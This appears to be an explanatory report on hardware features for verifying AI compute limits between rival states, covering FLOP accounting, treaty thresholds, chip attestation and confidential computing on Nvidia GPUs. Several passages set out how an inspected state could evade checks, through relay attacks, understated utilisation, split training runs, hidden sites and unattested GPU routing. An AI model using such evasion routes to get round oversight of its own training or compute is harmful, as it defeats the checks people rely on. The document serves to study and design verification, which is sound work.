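# Hardware features needed to verify limits on AI compute between rival states

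## What would a verified limit on AI compute between rivals involve?

A verified limit on AI compute is an agreement in which states restrict the computing work they devote to artificial intelligence and have the means to check each other's compliance. "Compute" here covers both the machines and the work they do. Rivals would want evidence that holds up against attempts to fake it, whereas friendly states might accept published figures and the word of a common supplier. Much of the research on verification focuses on getting that evidence from hardware, either the chips themselves or devices attached to them. No agreement limiting AI compute is in force, so current knowledge about verifying one comes from engineering analysis, security research on existing chips, early prototypes and the record of arms control, which are not equally reliable guides.

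### Chips, clusters and FLOP

An AI chip is a data-centre processor that carries out many simple arithmetic operations in parallel. The usual example is the high-end graphics processing unit, or GPU. Operators wire thousands of these chips into a cluster to work on one job, and a data centre can house several clusters. During training, which takes weeks or months, the chips pass large amounts of data through a model and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. During inference, they run the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. The same chip can do both, so an inspector who has counted the chips in a building knows how much computing could happen there, but not whether the chips are being used for training or inference.

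The unit of account is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. FLOP/s is the corresponding rate. The total for a job is

C = N × R × u × T

where N is the number of chips, R the peak rate of each in FLOP/s, u the share of that peak which the chips actually reach, and T the running time in seconds. Take 10,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about that of Nvidia's H100 from 2022, and run them for 90 days at 40 per cent of peak. The product is roughly 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For comparison, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, put the most powerful systems of 2024 at approximately 10²⁵. The formula also shows where a cheat has room, since a state that reports N and R truthfully can still misreport u or T.

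*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, written largely at the research institute RAND, argues that compute is easier to account for than the other ingredients of large AI projects. AI chips are specialised, and a large project needs thousands of them in buildings with heavy power and cooling. Few firms design the leading chips and fewer still can manufacture them, so an inspector can begin counting at a small number of places. Electricity has so many other uses that accounting for it would mean prying into much of an economy. Algorithms and data take up so little space that nobody could hope to find them all.

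A limit in FLOP is only a proxy for the AI capabilities that worry governments. Baker and colleagues concede that a rule such as "trained with fewer than X FLOP" may fail to keep dangerous capabilities out of a model. Chips also get faster and algorithms more efficient, so those capabilities become cheaper to develop every year. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could keep capabilities below a fixed level indefinitely. They see verification mainly as a way to oversee the most advanced systems, giving states time to prepare defences against what those systems can do.

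### Kinds of limit

Proposals restrict different things, so they require different evidence. One kind of cap forbids any single training run above an agreed number of FLOP, and Wasil and colleagues also consider a version that requires a licence for a run. To verify such a cap, the inspecting state must learn what the chips did and be able to recognise one large run that the operator has reported as several small ones.

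A cap on capacity restricts how many chips a state or a site may have, or how they may be networked. Counting chips is easier than reconstructing a computation, but this kind of cap lets a state train whatever it likes within its allowance. Under a limit on production, inspectors would count the chips made at factories and check whether they conform to any agreed design. Baker and colleagues treat rules on making and acquiring chips as a costly option that states might want if they needed more time to prepare their defences.

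The most drastic proposal is a halt. In the form Baker and colleagues describe, developers stop further training or large-scale deployment of a particular model for as long as it would pose unmanageable security risks, while other work continues. A selective halt is hard to verify because inspectors must distinguish the forbidden job from permitted ones on the same chips. Switching off all large clusters would be much easier to verify, since inspectors would only need to confirm that nothing was running, but it would require a far greater sacrifice from states.

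### Where diplomacy stands

Governments are some way from agreeing to any of these. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of what the US government now calls "super intelligence", and agreed on a communication channel for incidents. The White House fact sheet does not define what would count as an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). White House science director Michael Kratsios wrote at the time that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

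Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said beforehand that the dialogue would include sharing testing methods (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Afterwards, he reported an understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The leaders differed on wider rules. Trump objected that rules might slow innovation down, whereas Xi wanted people to stay in control of AI (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

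António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has gone further than either. In September he said that voluntary pauses which are "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" would not address the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, he urged states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year and to set up independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Neither the bilateral steps nor the UN call sets a limit on compute or gives anyone a right to inspect a data centre.

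### Two roles and four checks

If two rivals agreed on a limit, each would try to show that it complies and to find out whether the other does. Baker and colleagues call a state the Prover when it is being inspected and the Verifier when it is inspecting, terms they take from computer security. They allow that the Prover may be trying to prove something false.

Verification begins with the inspected state declaring which large clusters it and its companies own, and what they have used them for. The list of clusters is less sensitive than the reports of use; Baker and colleagues recall that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. To be checkable, the reports of use would have to include model weights, training data and code, which are among the most valuable things an AI company has. The inspecting state therefore needs a way to test this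 material without being able to copy it, and the inspected state needs to be sure that it can't be copied before handing anything over.

Starting from a framework that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses for nuclear material, Baker and colleagues reduce the task to four claims that the inspecting state has to verify:

1. *Declared uses happened as declared.* The inspected state cannot, for example, pass off the training of a large model as a climate simulation.
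2. *Declared uses obey the rule.* A perfectly honest declaration can describe a run that exceeds the cap, or a deployment that lacked a required approval.
3. *Known sites have no undeclared uses.* The declared jobs have to account for the work that the known chips did.
4. *No sites are hidden.* This covers secret data centres, undeclared clusters inside known ones, and large collections of scattered chips under one owner's control.

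The argument that these four claims suffice starts by dividing large uses of AI chips into declared and undeclared ones. If the inspected state declared the use, the declaration is false, accurately describes a breach, or accurately describes something permitted. If the state did not declare it, the work ran on either known chips or hidden ones. So if all four claims hold, there can be no large violation.

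In practice, the inspecting state will hold each claim with some probability. A state that wants to cheat needs to get past only one check, and it will choose the one where it is least likely to be caught. Suppose, for illustration, that the inspecting state would detect a false declaration 90% of the time and a hidden site 30% of the time. The cheating state would build a hidden site, and the chance of detection would be about 30%, no matter how much the inspecting state spent on examining declarations.

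A state could also exceed the limit by splitting its violation between sites. If the limit is 10,000 chips on undeclared work, a state that misuses 6,000 chips at a known site and keeps 6,000 more at a hidden one has broken it, though neither quantity alone would. Baker and colleagues suggest setting a lower threshold for each check, such as half the overall figure. With a ceiling of 5,000 in each place, the two together could not exceed 10,000. Each check must then detect smaller amounts, and methods that rely on sampling and estimates have trouble telling a small violation from noise.

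Partly for this reason, Baker and colleagues consider only large-scale activity, which they define as the use of thousands of high-end AI chips over multiple months, though they say a practical threshold might be much higher. This restriction keeps inspectors out of small computing centres and private homes. They acknowledge that it also leaves a gap, because an advanced model may not need to run at large scale to do harm.

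### Six layers of verification

There is more than one way to carry out the four checks. Baker and colleagues group the methods into six "layers", each of them a family of similar methods that could in principle perform all four checks by itself:

1. *On-chip security features:* the AI chips themselves keep traces of what they ran, for confidential analysis.
2. *Network taps:* separate devices intercept the data passing between chips, so that analysts can compare it with the declared work.
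3. *Analog sensors:* instruments such as power meters estimate how much work the chips did, and secured computers test whether the declared work is genuine and adds up to that amount.
4. *Whistleblower programmes:* staff get a protected channel, and an incentive, for reporting violations.
5. *Interviews:* inspectors question personnel and look for inconsistencies.
6. *National intelligence:* each state gathers its own evidence through human sources, intercepted signals and cyber operations.

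Several of the hardware methods have yet to be built or tested against a serious attacker, whereas whistleblowing, interviews and espionage have long histories in other fields. Baker and colleagues regard the six layers as largely independent, so that one can make up for the failure of another. This is plausible when the inspected parties are mostly companies, but less so for a powerful state. Whistleblower programmes and interviews both depend on how many people know of a violation and how loyal or frightened they are, so a government able to suppress one can probably suppress the other. The six layers may therefore provide fewer than six independent checks on such a government.

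### The hardest case

A rival great power has advantages that most inspected parties lack, and they compound one another. Its own staff are alone with the chips nearly all the time, and it decides who else may enter the building and when. It also chooses where to build. Wasil and colleagues list underground data centres, concealed cooling and sites inside power plants among the ways of evading satellites and energy monitoring.

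A state can also order its companies to collude. Many schemes for overseeing AI rely on one party reporting another, such as a cloud provider telling the authorities what a customer is doing. Baker and colleagues propose such reporting duties to help determine whether a company broke the rules alone or with its government's backing. But when the government is behind the violation, the provider and customer can give the same false account, and the state can supply documents that support it.

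A limit is harder to verify when the inspected state designs and makes its own chips. That state can use more chips than it admits, and Wasil and colleagues name local manufacture as a way around the tracking of imports. It can also decide what goes into the chips. A chip with secure boot, for instance, starts only with approved system software, and the vendor usually gives the approval. If the vendor answers to the inspected state, other states have little reason to trust that approval. Baker and colleagues suggest transferring the authority to the inspecting state, which helps with the software but would not reveal a change hidden in the circuits. These problems could arise with China. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers had ordered few of the American H200 chips they could buy under licence while China tries "to build out their own chip stack", though he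 also judged that effort to be "probably many years behind".

Finally, an inspected state with an advanced chip industry has the instruments and experts to open a chip and study its circuits. It can practise on other copies, ruining as many as it needs to, before tampering with one that an inspector will see. Chip makers including Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced forms of confidential computing, which is hardware isolation that hides data even from a machine's owner. Britain's AI Security Institute has used some of it in a pilot of confidential safety tests with the AI company Anthropic. The pilot is evidence that the method works between cooperating parties, but Baker and colleagues give reasons to expect that a capable attacker could break the present versions.

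When a company reports to its own government, the government can search its premises and compel its staff to testify. The company has no intelligence service to help it deceive the government, and it rarely owns a chip factory.

The inspected state must also consider that a chip or sensor designed by its rival could leak its models or switch off its data centres in a crisis. Baker and colleagues advise caution with any verification mechanism that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest that such a mechanism should act only when multiple parties approve. The two rivals would still have to agree on who those parties are.

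## Which quantities must be attested?

The two states must first agree on what the verification hardware should report, whoever controls it. Each report is an attestation, a statement about a device's identity, software or activity that the device signs and another party can check. The required contents depend on the limit being verified. To verify a cap on capacity, an inspecting state needs only facts about the chips. To verify a cap on training runs, it also needs facts about the work the chips did, and to verify a halt, it needs evidence that the work stopped.

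In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty with rules of all these kinds. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which fears that AI far smarter than humans would lead to human extinction, and they want the United States and China to lead a coalition that prevents anyone from building it. They concede that the political will for such a treaty is missing, but their definitions are specific enough to show what inspectors would have to measure.

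### Capacity: which chips, how many, how fast and where

Under the draft, each state has 120 days to register every cluster with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, and must update the register at least every 90 days. The entries cover the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the links between them.

Serial numbers let inspectors recognise a chip they have seen before. Without them, an operator could show inspectors the same batch at two sites in turn and keep a second batch at a secret site. An undercount of chips gives the inspected state spare computing capacity. An obvious way to cause one is to write off working chips as broken, so the draft counts chips as working until officials have overseen their destruction.

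Inspectors need chips' locations to know where to look and which chips could work together. They also need to know how the chips are networked, because a fast link can turn two modest clusters into one large one. The draft treats chips as a single cluster if they share a site, if the total bandwidth between their host machines exceeds 25 gigabits per second, or if they are networked to work on a job together. Distance is becoming less of a barrier to joint training. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could carry out a large training run together.

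Inspectors also have to convert different chips into a common unit. Scher and colleagues use the H100, which they rate at 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in a 16-bit number format. Chips work faster with shorter numbers, usually about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. For Nvidia's newer Rubin chips the ratio is 4.4, according to a comment by Vladimir Nesov in backslashN's Shortform (2026), a LessWrong thread. If so, a Rubin cluster that matches 10,000 H100s in 16-bit work would match 22,000 of them in 8-bit work. Their draft also gives a second measure, which multiplies a chip's rate by the length of the numbers in bits. That measure would reflect the difference if inspectors applied it to the 8-bit rate.

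From a complete register, the inspecting state knows the most its rival could compute, but not what it actually computed. Some proposals limit that maximum directly. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for AI agreements, two of which would ban processing speeds above a fixed level. Miotti and colleagues set the limit at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or roughly 10,000 H100s, and Aguirre sets it at 10²⁰ FLOP/s, or roughly 100,000. A cluster at the higher limit, running at 40 per cent of its peak speed, would need about 290 days to complete 10²⁷ FLOP. A speed limit therefore slows a forbidden run without requiring anyone to inspect the computation, but a patient state could still finish one.

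### Training runs: operations linked across chips and time

The register supplies the number of chips and their peak rate, two of the four factors that determine how many operations a job takes. For a cap on training runs, inspectors also need the other two, utilisation and running time, which they must get by observing the chips or from records they can test. Even with an accurate counter on every chip, they would need to know which chips worked on the same job so that they could add the counts together. A single chip falls far short of a threshold. One with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, running at 40 per cent utilisation, would take 79 years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

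The record also has to connect jobs over time, because a developer can stop training, save the model's weights and resume a month later on other machines. An operator could divide a run of 10²⁵ FLOP into twelve stages and declare each as a separate project of about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, under the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ for a new model. The draft sets a lower ceiling, 10²³, for further training of an existing model, which would raise the number of stages needed to about 90. Its definition of a training run, "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", might also be broad enough to cover the whole chain. But inspectors can apply either rule only if they can trace each model back to the weights from which its training started.

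The same lineage records show which models predate the agreement. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many have openly released weights, so nobody can recall them. The lower ceiling is meant to stop states from substantially improving them.

The inspecting state could learn a good deal about its rival's methods from an exact compute total for each run. AI companies usually keep such totals secret for competitive reasons. A device could reveal less by attesting only that a run stayed below the threshold, though someone would still have to check the calculation behind that claim.

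### Halts: chips that are off or doing permitted work

Verifying a complete halt requires the least information. If every chip is off, the number of operations is zero whatever the number format or the model, and the inspecting state learns almost nothing about its rival's work. The draft uses a halt as a fallback when inspectors cannot establish that chips are doing only permitted work. The operator must then switch the chips off, and inspectors or approved devices must keep confirming that they stay off. Occasional visits would not be enough, because the chips could be used for training between visits.

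A selective halt, which lets a state keep serving its existing models, requires more attestation. Inspectors need to know which model the chips ran and whether its weights changed, because a change would mean the operator was training it. If the attestation covered only the model shown to inspectors, an operator could train a second copy on the same machines.

Limits on communication between chips offer a cruder test that doesn't require access to the model. Training with the methods of 2025 needs far more bandwidth than inference. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but a slow connection to the outside. That connection could carry text but would be too slow for gradients, the corrections to a model's weights that chips exchange during training. The quantity to attest would then be bandwidth, though an undeclared cable would defeat the check.

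### What a 5 per cent error can hide

Take 100,000 chips with a peak rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, running at 40 per cent utilisation for 100 days:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

A 5 per cent error in the inspecting state's account of this work could leave out about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Small errors in the four factors roughly add, so errors of 1 per cent each in the number of chips, the peak rate and the running time, plus 2 per cent in utilisation, would be enough.

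Whether that matters depends on the threshold. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set thresholds for total training compute: the draft treaty, Aguirre's proposal, the proposal by Miotti and colleagues, and the one by Al Ramiah and colleagues for a "pause button" on AI development. The last column below gives each threshold as a share of the example's 100-day total. The inspecting state could rule out a hidden run as large as the threshold only if its error were smaller than this share.

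| Threshold | Where it appears | Share of the example total |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Draft treaty: approval and monitoring of runs | 0.003% |
| 10²³ FLOP | Draft treaty: ban on further training of existing models | 0.03% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Draft treaty: ban on new runs | 0.3% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Al Ramiah and colleagues: ban; Aguirre, and Miotti and colleagues: licensing | 3% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Aguirre, and Miotti and colleagues: ban | 290% |

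The missing 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be enough for 17 training runs at the draft's ceiling for new models. Scher and colleagues deliberately set that ceiling slightly below the compute used for models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which they estimate used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A ban starting at 10²⁷ FLOP would be far easier to verify, because the whole cluster could not perform that much computation in 100 days.

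But a ceiling that high could miss most of the models that matter. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, gives details of the company's training. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that set new performance benchmarks, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The figure includes training after the initial stage, according to backslashN, which cites a clarification from the company. The hidden work at the cluster in the example would be about a sixth of 10²⁶ FLOP. A state with a million such chips and the same 5 per cent error could hide 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, more than most of those Claude models needed.

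### Operations that are hard to count

The example assumes that everyone counts operations the same way. It uses a peak rate roughly equal to that of an H100 working with 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers the peak would double, and at the same utilisation the total would rise to 6.9 × 10²⁶, so an inspecting state that did not know the format could be wrong by a factor of two. This uncertainty already affects outside estimates. Nesov had guessed that one family of Claude models took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 8-bit numbers. After Anthropic's disclosure, he revised his guess to a 16-bit format and about half as much H100 time.

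To account for different number formats, the draft counts operations either as the chips performed them or as their 16-bit equivalents, whichever figure is higher. If conversion is proportional to the length of the numbers, an 8-bit operation counts as one and a 32-bit operation as two. An operator then could not lower its total by switching from 16-bit to shorter numbers, but inspectors would still need the format to be attested.

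Another problem is that hardware counters include repeated calculations, while estimates based on the size of the model and its training data leave them out. During training, chips often discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them later, and chips working in parallel may each perform the same step. A state could hide another job by declaring its operations as repeated work. Baker and colleagues name duplicated operations as a complication for compute accounting, which checks that declared workloads add up to all the work the known chips could have done.

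They also consider estimating the best utilisation that a given job could reach on a given cluster an unsolved problem. In the example, an operator that reported 30 per cent utilisation when its chips were achieving 40 per cent would conceal 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, five times as much as the 5 per cent error. Inspectors can count chips and check clocks, but a low utilisation figure may be the result of poor engineering, and they would need to know the job well to dispute that explanation.

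Reinforcement learning makes training hard to separate from inference. A model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour what worked. Producing the attempts, which developers call rollouts, is inference, and on any one chip it can look much like answering customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies publish a breakdown of their compute, with rollouts listed under internal inference. If a treaty counted only the chips that adjust the weights, an operator could omit much of the compute it uses for reinforcement learning.

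Leaving out reinforcement learning could matter a great deal. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Yet Radar Digital reports that they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on the same index, against 137 for GPT-4.5, which had the better pretraining result. Differences in data and test settings make these comparisons rough, but they are evidence against limiting only pretraining. Kaplan also warns that such a limit could push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

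The draft includes reinforcement learning in its definition of training. To enforce that, inspectors would have to trace whether inference outputs were fed into a training job. The log Dean and Larsen propose has a field for this, which would cover customer conversations as well as rollouts. Bandwidth limits would be a weaker safeguard here because rollouts can leave a cluster as text, although the updated weights would still have to be sent back.

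### Claims that something did not happen

An operator can prove that it ran a particular job by producing that job's records, but to prove that it did not run a forbidden one, it must account for everything else its chips did. Scher and Thiergart describe an accounting in chip-hours, in which the operator keeps a registry of what its chips did, inspectors verify the entries, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation.

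The cluster in the example provides 240 million chip-hours over its 100 days. At 40 per cent utilisation, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 690,000 chip-hours, equivalent to 290 chips running for the full 100 days. A run of 10²² FLOP would need three chips. To enforce the draft's thresholds, an inspecting state would therefore have to account for even a few racks of spare machines.

Real clusters contain many more spares than that. In a sample disclosure that Dean and Larsen drew up for an AI company, 7 per cent of the compute is idle, which includes spares, broken hardware and new racks not yet in service. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, that would be 7,000 chips. Evidence that a chip was off is therefore necessary even when the agreement permits the rest of the cluster to run.

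Dean and Larsen argue that thorough auditing could keep the error in such disclosures to about 6 per cent, even if companies had strong incentives to cheat. In the example, that error would be 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which could hide a run of 10²⁵ FLOP but not one of 10²⁶. Their estimate is for companies, and a rival government would be harder to audit.

### Thresholds that lose their meaning

As algorithms improve, even a perfectly verified threshold lets through more capable models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that pace, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP when the treaty is signed would take 1.1 × 10²³ two years later. After a little more than four years, it would take less than 10²² and need no approval. Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues credit the transformer,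 the design behind today's language models, with a 7.2-fold saving alone.

Anthropic's disclosure strengthens this objection. backslashN calls it "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute, because clusters too small for anyone to monitor may soon be able to train dangerous models. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require, and that "most" Claude models may not include the strongest. If one of the strongest, Fable 5.0, took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10²⁶ FLOP to match it. His numbers are guesses, and even if they are right, threefold improvement each year for another two years would reduce the requirement to about 10²⁵ FLOP.

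The erosion may be slower for small runs. Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods save little compute at small scale and much more at large scale. In his hypothetical example, one method raises efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 at 10²⁵ FLOP. If so, the rate of progress measured on the largest runs would overstate how quickly a low threshold becomes less effective.

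The usual reply to the objection is that states can lower the threshold as methods improve. Anthropic has asked for this in domestic regulation, recommending since June 2026 that rules for large developers apply from 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁶, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a cutoff of 10²⁵ could burden smaller developers. Rival states would face a further obstacle because, under the draft treaty, the head of its technical body could lower a threshold at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it.

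Each reduction in the ceiling also requires a more precise account. After two years of threefold annual improvement, a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10²³ to rule out the same capabilities. The tolerable error in the example would shrink from 0.3 to 0.03 per cent, and the number of chips that could complete a forbidden run unnoticed in 100 days would fall from 290 to 32. The smallest cluster a state had to register would shrink from 16 H100s to about two. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first. They judge that facilities with 10,000 H100s are mostly detectable if nobody tries to conceal them, and that detection becomes much harder below that size.

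States could instead try to slow the improvement itself. Scher and colleagues would ban research that makes frontier AI more capable. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, favours restricting the compute that companies use for research and development. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55, times R&D compute to the power 0.45, so halving the compute while labour stays constant slows progress by about 27 per cent. To verify such a restriction, inspectors would have to learn each job's purpose as well as its size. Dean and Larsen, whose breakdown depends on the same distinction, admit that they cannot crisply define research that improves capabilities and that many cases are borderline.

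## Which features on the chip could supply the evidence?

While an AI chip is running, it contains much of the information inspectors would want. Its memory holds the model's weights, its circuits count many of their operations, and recent designs can sign statements about the software they run. A rival could trust those statements only as much as it trusts the people who made the chip's keys, wrote its software and published the values used to check that software.

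### One attestation, step by step

Nvidia's H100 is a useful example, although the company has published only part of the chip's design. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of the rest from patents, open-source drivers and intercepted messages between the chip and its software. Nvidia built the process for customers who run private work on a cloud company's machines. Under an agreement between rivals, the inspected state would take the cloud company's role and the inspecting state would take the customer's.

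The factory burns a secret key into fuses on each chip, and Nvidia signs a certificate confirming that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU. The inspecting state has to trust that neither Nvidia nor its manufacturer kept a copy of the secret key, because anyone with a copy could sign reports in the chip's name without using the chip.

The next feature is secure boot, which lets a chip start only firmware (the low-level software that controls it) that has a valid signature. When the chip powers on, it runs code that nobody can alter because the code is part of the silicon. That code checks the signature on the first piece of firmware, and each piece then checks the next. The inspecting state must trust whoever holds the signing key, since that party could approve firmware with a hidden function. Some devices also have rollback protection, which blocks firmware versions numbered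 below a minimum stored in secure memory (Petrie and Aarne 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*). This stops an operator from reinstalling an old version with a known flaw.

The chip also measures the firmware by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the code changes. The H100 combines these fingerprints with its fused secret to derive a second key, the attestation key, so altered firmware would produce a different key. The weak point is the code that takes the first measurement. Baker and colleagues warn that malicious firmware might hide its own changes. The inspecting state would have to trust the maker of the measuring code or use a microscope to examine the memory that stores it.

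The inspecting state sends a random number that it has never used before, and the chip must include it in the signed reply, so the operator cannot replay an old report. For this step the state needs to trust only its own source of random numbers. But the reply proves only that a genuine chip answered just now, and the operator may have passed the request to a compliant chip in another machine. Nertney and Gilson (2026), who work on attestation at Nvidia, named such relay attacks as a challenge in the summary of a conference talk.

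The H100's signed report has room for 64 fingerprints of firmware and settings. The inspecting state verifies the signature through a chain of five certificates that ends with Nvidia's root certificate. It should keep its own copy of the root, in case the operator's software supplies a false one. It also asks an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates, so it has to trust Nvidia to detect and disclose stolen keys.

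Finally, the inspecting state compares the fingerprints with a list of correct ones, which Nvidia also supplies. A match proves that the chip started with firmware Nvidia published. Most of that firmware is closed, so an outsider can't tell what else it does. If nobody trusts the designer, Baker and colleagues suggest that the two states produce the list of correct fingerprints together, by emulating a compliant start-up on secure hardware.

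This process favours the vendor's home country. If Chinese data centres ran H100s, American inspectors could have some confidence in Nvidia's keys, firmware and reference values. China would have much less reason to accept the same kind of report from an American data centre, because an American company would be vouching for American compliance at nearly every step. The reverse would be true of Huawei's chips.

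Attestation also leaves periods unchecked. It is typically a one-time event at start-up, according to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, and the owner can change the protected-mode setting before the next reset. An operator could attest, finish the declared job, restart the chip without protection and run something else. Baker and colleagues propose several remedies, including firmware that stops the owner from turning protection off and a counter that records every clock cycle the chip runs without approved firmware. Inspectors could also send queries at random times and require fast replies. Vendors have tried to make secure boot permanent on other products, but attackers found flaws in those attempts.

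### Confidential computing on many chips at once

In confidential computing, a job runs inside a virtual machine, and the server's main processor, or CPU, encrypts that machine's memory. Data also travel to the GPU encrypted. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, the generation after the H100's, release their session keys only after the attestation evidence passes verification, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). That evidence covers the CPU as well as the GPU, so the inspecting state also has to trust the CPU's vendor, usually Intel or AMD.

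The first version of Nvidia's confidential computing covered a single GPU. For servers with eight H100s or H200s, Nvidia added a mode that attests the GPUs and the four switches between them but leaves the traffic on those links unencrypted. Blackwell chips have circuits to encrypt the links, but the software took longer to arrive. In August 2025, Nvidia's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* listed the B200, a Blackwell chip, for single-GPU use. A customer later confirmed in a thread on Nvidia's forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, that eight B200s were working together with full encryption. Nvidia also gives eight as the maximum for the newer B300.

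Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested a B300 server, which its owner can divide into protected groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs. Two GPUs in one group exchanged data at 510 gigabytes per second, and two groups ran side by side, each with access only to its own chips. A software bug prevented a workload from running on all eight. They also found that the server's owner runs the program that sets up the connections between GPUs, and that the attestation evidence covers neither that program nor the routing tables it writes. An inspected state could therefore attest every GPU correctly while inspectors remained unable to confirm where the traffic went.

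Nvidia's newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, has 72 GPUs in a rack. According to Nvidia's own description, the whole rack is one protected environment with encrypted links throughout. Mitchell (2026) reports in *NVIDIA puts Vera Rubin into production for AI inference* that the system went into full production in August, paired with a separate inference chip. Nertney and Gilson mention an Nvidia method for protecting jobs that span several servers, but they say it is a challenge to attest dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as a single system. A training run on 10,000 GPUs would need 139 of these racks, or 1,250 eight-GPU servers. Unless one attestation can cover them all, inspectors would receive separate evidence from each rack or server and have to work out which ones had trained the same model.

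Protection barely slows work inside the GPU. In Yin and Wang's tests, the B300 multiplied matrices at 99.8 per cent of its normal speed. But protection makes moving data between CPU and GPU much slower, and the server produced 13 to 27 per cent less output when running language models. In one test, changing a single software setting closed 57 per cent of the gap. Nvidia's own tests of a different model and software found losses of 1 to 7.5 per cent. All these figures are for inference, so the slowdown in training could differ. Because the slowdown varies this much, an operator could use it as another excuse for reporting low utilisation.

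Gu and colleagues also found that the owner of a machine with an H100 could read most of the metadata on commands passing between the driver and the GPU, and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop some of those commands. They reported this to Nvidia. The company's threat model excludes attacks that open the chip package, which a state laboratory might well attempt.

### Certificates for what the chips did

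Even a perfect attestation at start-up would identify the software that loaded but not the job it then ran. A workload certificate would add a signed record of that job, showing, for instance, that certain weights came from certain code and data. In the design Baker and colleagues outline, the operator labels each job as training or inference and states where in memory the weights and data will be. Approved system software then checks these labels against the code and the movement of data, and signs either the result or a log for inspectors to test later.

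The software has to identify the trained model from what the chips do internally, because an operator could encode forbidden weights in harmless-looking output from the cluster. During training, for example, chips regularly combine their corrections to the weights, and that traffic should involve the memory labelled as weights. Baker and colleagues list detecting deliberately disguised models and data as an open research problem. Operators could also mix compliant chips with others that keep no records, so the compliant chips would need to authenticate every chip they exchange data with.

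The idea of chips keeping such records goes back to 2023, when Yonadav Shavit proposed that they log snapshots of a model's weights during training. Inspectors could later re-run part of the declared training and check whether it reproduced a snapshot. Developers have since built more modest systems. Petrie and Aarne describe work by two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, on credible records of how a model was trained. The companies' approach relies on protected software on the CPUs that manage AI chips. Baker and colleagues cite an open-source version as a limited form of workload certificate.

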